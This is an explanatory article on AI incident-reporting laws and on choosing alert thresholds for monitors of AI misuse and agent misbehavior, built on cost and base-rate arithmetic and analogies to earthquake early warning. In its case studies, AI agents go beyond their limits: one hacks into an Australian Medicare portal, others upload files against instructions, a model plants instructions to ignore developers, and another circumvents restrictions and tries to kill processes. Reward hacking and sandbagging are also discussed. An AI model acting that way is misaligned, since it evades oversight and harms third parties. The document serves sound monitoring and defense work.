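Only the fourth item on the list can apply before anyone is hurt or property is destroyed, and applying it takes judgement. A company that based its alerts on this list would ignore an agent that broke into a hospital's computers and left without doing damage.

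According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's internal response plan defines an incident more broadly than reporting laws do, to suit operational decisions. Staff first assess whether an event qualifies and how severe it is, and then check whether any law requires a report. This seems the right order, because an alert should go off early enough for someone to prevent the harm that would make the incident reportable.

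The laws also differ on when the time limit starts. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Accounts from December 2025, before the final amendments, differ on when the 72 hours begin. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote wording that starts them when the developer determines that an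 incident has occurred, while CIO Dive reported that they start when the developer learns of it. The two could be weeks apart if an investigation is slow. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and might clarify such points.

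Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains one of the European Union's two sets of deadlines for reporting AI incidents. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is shorter for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so companies need to check which duties currently apply to them.

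The other set is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. After becoming aware of an incident, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
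| California, SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Determining or learning that an incident occurred (accounts differ) | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A link to the AI system, established or reasonably likely | Immediately, and normally within 15 days of awareness |
| EU code of practice | Awareness | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm |

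None of these deadlines is counted from when the incident happens, so a company with a poor monitor can meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it occurred.

### OpenAI's disclosure targets and the Medicare breach

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary process for publicly disclosing cases of misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases and third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

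The process covers much more than California's law does. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". In one case, agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own context summaries, including directions to ignore developer messages. Fried and Sabin mention no injuries in any of the six cases. The context-summary case might meet California's fourth definition, but only if it materially increased catastrophic risk.

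A breach earlier that year is a good test of these targets. On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

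| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after a review of billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
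| September 19 | By about this date, the news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

If OpenAI had applied its later targets, counting from August 12, it would have published the case by August 20 or August 28. But the case involved a third party, so it would probably have gone on the slow track, which has no fixed number of days. The targets are also for publication, and a company that breaks into someone's system should tell the owner well before it publishes.

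The legal deadlines would not have helped much either. Information Age reports no injury and no deception of OpenAI's own monitoring, so the breach probably falls outside California's definition. If it had qualified, California's 15 days would have ended by August 27, two weeks before the email. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied and started on August 12, it would have ended on August 15. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But the longest delay, up to 54 days, came before OpenAI had documented the breach, and only faster detection would have shortened it, not a reporting deadline.

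More time was lost because OpenAI wrote to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The choice of address was consistent with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which OpenAI prefers to use an organization's security email address and generally follows its procedures for receiving reports. That approach works for a flaw that nobody has exploited, but an agent had already exploited this one. The email also described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look routine.

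### A specification for one alert

The following specification is for an alert that triggers when an agent reaches a system it was not authorized to use. The numbers are illustrative, and a company would need to replace them with its own.

The event is any attempt by an agent, successful or not, to get data or control that its task and permissions do not allow, on the company's systems or anyone else's. Approved security tests stay in the log under a separate label. The evidence is the full record of the agent's commands and network requests, including what it sent and what came back.

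| Tier | Threshold | Recipient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent contacts a system that is not on its task's approved list | Log only | Keep the session record for a year |
| 2 | An automated reviewer estimates at least a 20% chance of an unauthorized attempt | On-call engineer | Pause the agent immediately and review the case within 30 minutes |
| 3 | The record shows that the agent used a credential nobody gave it, ran an unauthorized command or read non-public data without permission | On-call engineer and head of security | Keep the agent paused, revoke its access and search other sessions for the same behavior |
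| 4 | A person confirms a tier 3 case that involves someone else's system | The owner's security team and the company's lawyers | Tell the owner within 24 hours of the first alert, by phone as well as email, until a named person acknowledges it. Check legal deadlines |

The 24-hour deadline in tier 4 runs from the first alert, so a slow investigation can't postpone the notice. If staff can't confirm the case in that time, they should still send the owner a short warning and explain what remains uncertain.

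In the Medicare case, an approved list alone might have missed the breach, because the agent's task gave it a plausible reason to visit a public statistics portal and it got in by sending instructions through the public interface. To catch it, the tier 2 reviewer would have had to read what the agent sent. The reviewer might have had an earlier chance, because the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Failed attempts count as events, so an alert at that point could have paused the agent before it reached the Medicare portal.

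The 20% in tier 2 is the hardest entry to justify. It depends on how much work a mistaken pause wastes, how much damage a missed attempt could do, and how often agents make such attempts.

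## Calculating a threshold from costs and base rates

It makes sense to pause an agent once the chance of an unauthorized attempt reaches 20% if a timely pause avoids four times as much harm as a mistaken pause causes. If a timely pause avoids 99 times as much, the threshold should be 1%. Both thresholds come from a short calculation that works for any alert.

Suppose *p* is the probability that a case is a real event, *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *L* is the harm that a timely alert avoids. An alert about a harmless case wastes *F*. The case is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so alerting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Silence about a real event gives up *L*, and the case is real with probability *p*, so silence has an expected cost of *pL*. The company should alert when silence costs more:

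*pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

With *F* = 1 and *L* = 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Out of 100 cases that each have a 1% chance of being real, on average 99 are harmless and one is real. Alerting on all of them wastes 99 on false alarms and avoids a loss of 99, so the company breaks even. If each case has a 2% chance, alerting wastes 98 and avoids a loss of 198. *F* and *L* can be in dollars, hours or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both.

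Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) follows Elkan, the usual reference in computer science, and notes that each case can have its own threshold. For example, *L* might be 9 for an agent in an isolated test environment and 999 for one with access to customer records. With *F* = 1, the company should pause the first at 10% and the second at 0.1%.

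The rule treats the choice as now or never. Waiting for more evidence is often a third option, with a cost of its own.

### Why L is the harm avoided

*L* should include only the harm that responding to the alert would prevent. Using the whole harm of an incident is a common mistake, because an alert can't undo harm that has already happened and the response rarely stops all the rest.

*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which deals with detecting an irregular heartbeat, makes this explicit by giving a cost to each of the four possible outcomes:

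threshold = (*C*<sub>FP</sub> − *C*<sub>TN</sub>) / [(*C*<sub>FP</sub> − *C*<sub>TN</sub>) + (*C*<sub>FN</sub> − *C*<sub>TP</sub>)]

Here *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false alarm, *C*<sub>TN</sub> of a correct non-alert, *C*<sub>FN</sub> of a missed event and *C*<sub>TP</sub> of a correct alert. So *F* is the extra cost of alerting on a harmless case, and *L* is the extra cost of missing a real event rather than catching it.

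Suppose an agent is deleting records and would do $100,000 of damage if nobody stopped it. By the time a pause takes effect, $70,000 of that damage is done, and the pause itself costs $1,000 in lost work. Catching the event costs $71,000 and missing it costs $100,000, so *L* is $29,000. With *F* at $1,000, the threshold is 1,000/30,000, or 3.3%. Someone who used the full $100,000 for *L* would get about 1% and pause agents in many cases where the pause does more harm than good.

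If the alert comes after the last record is gone, *L* is negative, because the pause has a cost and saves nothing. Protecting the records can't justify the pause at any probability, although the pause might still protect something else. The same is true in medicine. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* defines the benefit of treatment as the difference it makes to a patient who has the disease, so a doctor has no reason to start treating even a deadly disease if no treatment is effective.

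### Turning a score into a probability

The formula requires calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) warns, but most monitors produce only scores. A monitor is calibrated if, among the cases it gives a 1% probability, about one in 100 is real. A monitor that ranks cases perfectly can still be badly calibrated, for instance if it assigns 0.8 to every case with a true probability of 0.01.

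Test data often cause this problem because they usually contain a far higher share of real events than live traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of monitors for AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets.

Suppose a company calibrates a monitor on data in which half the cases are real, and the monitor gives a new case a 90% chance of being real, or odds of 9 to 1. To correct for the base rate, the company multiplies these odds by the odds that a random live case is real. If 2% of live cases are real, the 90% becomes about 16%. If one in a million is real, it becomes 0.0009%. This correction works only if real and harmless cases each look the same in live traffic as in the calibration data, and harmless cases often look different.

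### What the earthquake simulations found

Minson and colleagues applied a version of the cost rule to earthquakes. They defined *r* as the damage a precaution prevents divided by the cost of the precaution. In their example, strong shaking jams a printing company's presses. A jam costs $1,000 and shutting down the presses first costs $200, so *r* is 5. The company pays for the shutdown even when the earthquake is real, so *F* is $200 and *L* is $800 ($1,000 minus $200). The threshold is therefore 20%, or 1/*r*.

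As the first section described, shutting down the presses only when the expected shaking reaches the level that jams them misses most of the damaging earthquakes, because actual shaking varies by about a factor of two around the expected value. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude can release energy differently, and the waves change as they pass through different rock and soil.

That would matter less if strong and weak earthquakes were equally common. In California, as elsewhere, each step down of one magnitude brings about ten times as many earthquakes, while the expected shaking at a given distance only halves. An earthquake whose expected shaking is exactly at the damage level has a 50% chance of doing damage. An earthquake one magnitude smaller at the same distance does damage only if it shakes at least twice as hard as expected, which has a chance of about 16%, so ten of them produce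 1.6 damaging events on average. A system that alerts only when expected shaking reaches the damage level misses all the damaging events from the smaller earthquakes.

Minson and colleagues got similar results when they placed the user in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento or Bakersfield and simulated 480,000 years of earthquakes. They then varied the alert threshold for a user who suffers damage at 20% of the acceleration of gravity. The table gives their error rates and the share of preventable losses that the user avoids. Some entries in the table are calculated from their formula, which in terms of precision and recall is

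share of losses avoided = recall × [1 − 1/(*r* × precision)]

| Alert when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses avoided if *r* = 100 | Losses avoided by the printer (*r* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

"False" here includes precautionary alerts.

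A user with *r* = 100 does best with the lowest threshold in the table, even though nearly four in five alerts are false. Someone who gets under a desk is probably in this position, because the precaution takes seconds and a falling bookcase can cause serious injury. The printer does best at 10%, the closest threshold below its calculated 20%, and loses almost all the benefit at 5%. For a nuclear power plant, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million, earthquake alerts may not be worth acting on.

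Saunders and colleagues used 143 past earthquakes, of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3, to find the best alert threshold for each target shaking intensity from MMI 4 to MMI 6. Their preferred thresholds maximize correct alerts while keeping most precautionary alerts in places where people probably still feel shaking. These thresholds also gave the longest warnings. Saunders explained in a seminar that lowering the threshold is equivalent to including the uncertainty of the shaking forecast in the alert area.

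*Optimizing earthquake early warning alert distance strategies* (Saunders, Aagaard and colleagues, 2020) uses 91,000 survey responses about the two Ridgecrest earthquakes of 2019. An alert area based only on the expected shaking would have included fewer than 20% of the people who felt MMI 4 or more. Adding a wide margin for uncertainty would have raised this to more than 94%. But in the magnitude 6.4 earthquake, alerting 95% of the 5 million people who felt that level of shaking would also have meant alerting 14 million who had no need to protect themselves.

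Alerting the wider area therefore reaches at least 3.75 million more people who need the alert, but it also produces up to 14 million unnecessary alerts, or fewer than four for each of those additional people. That seems worthwhile if an unnecessary alert causes only a moment's fright. It is less clear that it's worthwhile if people stop responding after several such alerts.

A low threshold can also make up for an estimate that is somewhat too small. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed recordings of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey through one of ShakeAlert's algorithms. The algorithm never estimated a magnitude above 6.7, but with an alert threshold of MMI 3 or 4, some places with strong shaking would still have had up to 20 seconds of warning.

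### What a low base rate does to an AI monitor

In the earthquake simulation, about one alert in five was correct even at the 5% threshold. An AI company's alerts can be correct far less often, because the events it looks for may be much rarer among the cases it scores.

In a hypothetical example, suppose a company handles ten million conversations a day and ten of them are attempts at serious harm. A sensitive monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches nine of the ten but also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so its precision is 0.09%. If the company raises the threshold until recall falls to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.001%, the monitor catches six of the ten and flags about 100 harmless conversations.

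The cost column below counts each false alarm as *F* = 1 and each missed event as *L* = 99. It leaves out the cost of running the monitor. The last row adds a second check, which the next subsection explains.

| Design | Real cases caught | False alarms | Precision | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 of 10 | 0 | None | 990 |
| Sensitive monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 10,099 |
| Strict monitor | 6 | 100 | 5.7% | 496 |
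| Sensitive monitor with a second check | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 288 |

At these costs, the sensitive monitor is about ten times worse than no monitor. It becomes better than no monitor only when catching a real case justifies about 1,100 false alarms.

Even then, the sensitive monitor may be the wrong choice. It catches three more cases than the strict monitor but causes 9,900 more false alarms, or 3,300 for each extra case. If catching a case is worth 2,000 false alarms, the sensitive monitor is better than none, but the strict one is better still. The cost rule applies to the weakest alert the company still sends. Precision is an average over all alerts, so a few very strong cases can make it respectable even when the threshold is too low.

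Before the monitor looks at a conversation, the odds that it is a real case are about 1 to 1,000,000. The 1% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, so the evidence must be about 10,000 times as likely to appear in a real case as in a harmless one. For a flag, this *likelihood ratio* equals recall divided by the false positive rate. It is 900 for the sensitive monitor, which is too low, and 60,000 for the strict one, which is high enough.

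Detectors in published tests can be much weaker than this. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors for hijacked agents, which follow instructions an attacker has planted in something they read, such as an email. On synthetic sessions, one detector scored 0.879 on a standard scale of ranking ability, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was only 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every correct one, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4. On a test set that was half attacks, the same detector would have a precision of about 80%, and a reader who saw only that figure could easily think it was ready to use.

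Precision also depends on how much of the harmless traffic resembles attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues varied that share, the detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% at the same 2% attack rate. A company with many customers in computer security should therefore expect more false alarms than one whose customers mostly write marketing copy, even if both use the same monitor and have the same base rate.

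Criminal courts have had a similar problem for longer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out that major studies of pretrial risk assessment tools rarely report precision at the thresholds in use. Because violence is rare, many people flagged as "high-risk" would never have become violent.

### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the sensitive monitor's false alarms while keeping most of the real cases it catches. Suppose the check looks only at the roughly 10,000 conversations that the monitor flagged, and keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones. About eight real cases and 100 false alarms remain. The strict monitor causes roughly as many false alarms but catches two fewer real cases.

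If the two checks make their errors independently, the company can multiply their recalls and their false positive rates. The combined recall is 90% × 90%, or 81%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001%. The likelihood ratios also multiply, so the combined ratio is 900 × 90, or 81,000.

As the false alert in Nevada showed, that assumption can fail. *Agentic Security* (2026) notes that two checks from the same family of AI models tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. It models this with a number between 0 and 1 for how often the second check simply repeats the first one's mistake. Applied to the example, with real cases unaffected, this gives:

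| How often the second check repeats a mistake | False alarms left | Precision | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 7.5% | 288 |
| 10% of the time | 1,090 | 0.7% | 1,278 |
| 50% of the time | 5,050 | 0.2% | 5,238 |
| Always | 10,000 | 0.08% | 10,188 |

At 10%, the two checks together cost more than having no monitor, and they break even at about 7%. The result is so sensitive because the second check has to clear 99 of every 100 false alarms, and a small group of cases that reliably fool both checks quickly outnumbers the rest.

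Shared errors of this size are common in tests. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two programs sort 82,332 records of network traffic by severity. Each was wrong on about 19% or 20% of the records. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of records, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The programs used quite different methods but were trained on the same data and used the same features. When McDonnell and colleagues gave one program more computing power, it became slightly more accurate, and its errors overlapped more with the other's.

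Adding more checks helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items, and their combined verdict carried about as much information as two independent verdicts. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average.

These experiments measured all kinds of errors, so the overlap among false alarms in a misuse monitor could be larger or smaller. A company can measure the overlap by testing the second check on conversations that the first one wrongly flagged. A test on ordinary traffic would be misleading because most ordinary conversations are easy to clear. To reduce the overlap, *Agentic Security* recommends a second check that differs in a meaningful way, such as a model from another provider, another type of evidence,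 or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. For an agent, the second check could look at network records while the first reads the agent's own messages.

The company also has to decide how to combine the checks. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes *confirmation*, where both checks must flag a conversation to trigger an alert, from *screening*, where the second check runs on what the first one cleared and either flag is enough. The example above uses confirmation. With screening and the same error rates, the company would catch 9.9 of the ten real cases but flag about 110,000 harmless conversations. Screening could still suit an action that has almost no downside, such as keeping a log.

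Both Anthropic and OpenAI use two-stage checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's system, in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to ones that use more compute. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 extra refusals at ten million harmless queries a day. The newer version adds only about 1% to computing costs and refuses far fewer harmless queries.

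For its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to find conversations about cybersecurity. A slower model then checks whether each response falls into a threat category and blocks high-risk responses. Because the two stages check for different things, their errors probably overlap less. But the first stage also removes the easy cases. The harmless conversations that remain include those of professionals testing their own systems, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may flag some valuable defensive work.

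### Objections to the cost rule

The formula needs only the ratio between the harm of a stolen identity and the harm of a wrongly closed account, so a company doesn't have to put a price on either, which many people object is impossible. To estimate such a ratio, it can ask experienced staff how many wrongly paused agents they would accept to stop one theft of customer data. Doctors routinely make such judgements. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that they may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

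Every threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody chose one. A company that suspends accounts at a 50% probability of misuse treats a wrongful suspension as exactly as bad as the harm a correct one prevents, and the threshold is wrong if nobody at the company believes that.

When the ratio is uncertain, the company should average the possible values of *L*, not the thresholds they lead to. Suppose *L* is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times *F*. The average is 505 times *F*, which gives a threshold of about 0.2%. Averaging the two thresholds, 9.1% and 0.1%, would give 4.6%, and the company would ignore many cases that it should act on.

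Data can sometimes replace part of the guesswork. Cochran and Husker wrote in *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019) that researchers were only beginning to understand how people respond to earthquake alerts and often relied on anecdotes. A later paper, *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off*, used Israeli records of people injured indirectly during missile attacks to estimate how many people would hurt themselves responding to an unnecessary earthquake alert. It found that early, uncertain alerts lead to much lower injury costs than delayed ones. An AI company could similarly use its appeals records to estimate how much a wrongful suspension harms people, though those records would leave out anyone who never appeals.

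A harder problem is that the people who pay for false alarms are usually not the people correct alerts protect. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs the company $20 in staff time and the innocent user $480 in lost work. A correct suspension saves the company $80 and a fraudster's victims $4,420.

| Whose costs count | *F* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $500 | $4,500 | 10% |
| The company's only | $20 | $80 | 20% |
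| The company's and the victims' | $20 | $4,500 | 0.4% |
| The company's and the innocent user's | $500 | $80 | 86% |

A company that counts only its own costs can set its threshold too high or too low. Counting everyone's costs corrects this, but it treats a loss to an innocent user as acceptable whenever other people gain more. Many people would reject that for serious penalties, and they can reasonably ask for a limit that applies however much others gain, such as a maximum rate of wrongful suspensions.

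Such a limit should also hold for each group of users, because errors may be concentrated in some groups. The same paper on rare violence argues that watching some groups more closely than others is unfair and can lower the best precision any classifier can achieve. A company can also reduce *F* directly, for example by restricting one feature of an account while it investigates instead of closing the account.

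The calculation can also give an impractical threshold when the harm is catastrophic. If a timely alert could prevent a disaster a billion times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about one in a billion. In the example of ten million conversations, the sensitive monitor misses one real case, so a conversation it clears still has about a one in ten million chance of being a real case. That is 100 times the threshold, so the company would have to alert on every conversation.

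An alert avoids a disaster only if someone acts on it. If the company sends ten million alerts a day to reviewers who can read 1,000, each alert has a one in 10,000 chance of being read. That cuts *L* by a factor of 10,000 and raises the threshold to about one in 100,000, so none of the conversations that the monitor cleared would trigger an alert. The formula handles one case at a time and takes *L* as given, so a company that sends many alerts has to work out the threshold and the effect on its reviewers together. It should also be suspicious of the probabilities, because no company has enough confirmed disasters to tell a chance of one in a billion from one in ten million.

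Very large harms justify taking a small action on every case, such as running an automated check. Because *F* is tiny for each check, the company can run a second or third one on far more conversations than its staff could read.

For alerts that go to people, a company can set a fixed limit on volume. It ranks cases by expected benefit, *pL* − (1 − *p*)*F*, and sends the highest-ranked ones, up to the limit. With *F* = 1, a 1% chance of avoiding a harm of 100,000 ranks above a 50% chance of avoiding a harm of 100. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) adapts the cost-based threshold to limited resources in this general way. McDonnell and colleagues set one of their thresholds so that it sent about 6.8% of cases to human analysts, a workload they considered plausible. On a day with unusually many real attacks, a fixed limit makes the company ignore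 some of them, so someone should have the authority to raise it.

The opposite approach is to limit missed events. *What to expect when you are expecting earthquake early warning* (Minson, Cochran and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing a target, such as a warning for at least 95% of the times that shaking reaches a given level, and then adjusting the alert criteria in each place to meet it. Users find such a target easier to understand than a cost ratio. Seismologists can use instrument records to check whether they met it, but an AI company often can't tell how many real cases it missed.

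A company may be unable to meet both limits at once. In the example, no design in the table achieves both at most 100 false alarms a day and at least 90% recall. The strict monitor catches only 60% of real cases, and the sensitive monitor with an independent second check catches 81%. Moving the threshold would improve one measure and worsen the other, so the company needs a better monitor or has to relax one of its limits.

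## Measuring false alarms and missed events when real incidents are rare

A company can count its false alarms by having people review its alerts. Missed events are harder to count because they are among the cases nobody reviewed. In the first section's invented example, reviewers would see 80 correct alerts and 999 false ones, but the 20 missed events would be among the 98,921 conversations that set off no alert.

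Precision is therefore easy to measure. If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen alerts and confirm 100 of them, precision is about 25%, give or take four percentage points. The false positive rate is also easy to estimate when real events are rare, because almost all traffic is harmless and the rate can't be much higher than the share of all cases that set off an alert. OpenAI, for instance, had roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of coding-agent sessions, so the false positive rate at that level was at most about 0.01%, even if every alert was false.

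None of these figures measures missed incidents. If OpenAI's monitor had overlooked another 1,000 incidents, the figures would be the same. The lack of top-level alerts from real sessions could mean that nothing severe happened or that the monitor failed to recognize a severe incident.

### Why random audits find so little

The obvious way to look for missed events is to read a random sample of the conversations that set off no alert. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of them and find no real case. If a share *q* of all such conversations are real cases, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *q*)<sup>10,000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

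(1 − *q*)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05

This gives a *q* of about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. After finding nothing in *n* cases, statisticians often approximate the upper bound as 3/*n*.

A rate of three in 10,000 allows up to 3,000 missed cases across ten million conversations. If the monitor caught nine real cases in the same traffic, its recall could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%. The audit rules out misuse on a very large scale, but it can't show whether the monitor is good or nearly useless.

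Enlarging the sample reduces uncertainty only slowly. To show that at most ten real cases remain among ten million conversations, reviewers would have to read about three million and find no real cases. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or about a year for 50 people.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judge one harmless conversation in 1,000 to be misuse, an audit of 10,000 conversations will produce about ten false reports of missed misuse. Extrapolated to ten million conversations, the error adds about 10,000 cases to the estimate. A second reviewer should therefore check each apparent miss before anyone uses it in an estimate.

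Audits can still be useful alongside other methods. OpenAI evaluates its newer internal monitoring system using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (in which people deliberately try to defeat the system) and audits of current traffic.

### Sampling just below the threshold

Reviewers will find more missed events if they look where the monitor was nearly suspicious enough to send an alert. Suppose they again have time to read 10,000 conversations out of ten million, but choose them according to the monitor's score. The numbers are invented:

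| Monitor's score | Conversations | Read | Real cases found | Estimated missed cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 40 | About 90 |
| Medium | 480,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 480 |
| Low | 9,500,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,700 |

Reviewers read one in ten of the conversations just below the threshold, so each real case they found there represents about ten. A purely random sample of 10,000 conversations would have had only a 4% chance of including any of those 40 cases.

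The company can also use the first row to decide whether to move its threshold. About 0.2% of the conversations just below the threshold are real cases. By the cost rule in the previous section, alerting on them is worthwhile only if a timely alert saves more than 499 times the cost of a false alarm.

The last row shows the weakness of this method. Up to 5,700 real cases could remain among the low-scoring conversations, a higher upper limit than the random audit gave, because reviewers read fewer of those conversations. If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of fraud at all, perhaps because the users write in a language it handles badly, those conversations will get low scores and reviewers will rarely see them. To find such cases, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as a customer's complaint about a scam.

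### Replaying recorded incidents

A company can also test its monitor on incidents it already knows about. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had done this with the long-running model it had paused. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it, sometimes through a series of steps that each seemed acceptable. OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole series of actions. It then recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with new safeguards.

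The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One of those judgements seems too lenient. The model had issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. When a company rates the severity of missed events, it should consider potential harm as well as actual harm.

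Replaying past events is more informative for earthquake alerts than for AI monitors. Seismometers record the shaking whether or not ShakeAlert sends an alert, so engineers have recordings of both the earthquakes it caught and the ones it missed. An AI company's archive contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. If those incidents were unusually easy to spot, a monitor could detect all of them and still miss most real incidents.

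Engineers can also replay a recorded earthquake exactly, while an AI agent may behave differently on a second run. OpenAI cautions that its replays don't always reproduce the original misbehavior, partly because it can't perfectly recreate the environment. A company can avoid this problem by giving the monitor the stored record of the original session. This shows whether the monitor would have sent an alert, but not what the agent would have done after a pause or a warning.

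Even earthquake engineers have few recordings of very large earthquakes from their own region, so they use recordings from other regions, as Marcou and colleagues did with the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. AI companies could similarly test their monitors on incidents that other companies have published.

### Planting test cases

A company can measure recall even when real incidents are rare by planting staged cases, because it can make as many as it needs. Suppose it adds 100 staged fraud attempts to live traffic and the monitor flags 90. Recall on the staged attempts is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 95%. That interval is the same whether real fraud makes up one conversation in a hundred or one in ten million. If reviewers don't know which cases are staged, the company can also measure how often they dismiss a correct alert.

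People can stage only the incidents they think of. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models searched agents' logs for misbehavior. The models caught about 98% of reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) and 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but all the sandbagging cases were synthetic. An agent that sandbagged in real work might leave fewer signs, so it could be caught less often.

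The study also illustrates why precision shouldn't be estimated from a planted test. The auditors raised three false alarms for every two correct ones, a precision of 40%. Precision would be lower in live traffic if misbehavior is rarer there.

Red teams can produce more realistic attacks, because they learn from each failed attempt and try something else. In the summer of 2026, two researchers from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI told METR that it had since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards. An exercise like this can prove that someone could get past a monitor, but it can't measure how often that happens.

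### Comparing the monitor with other reports

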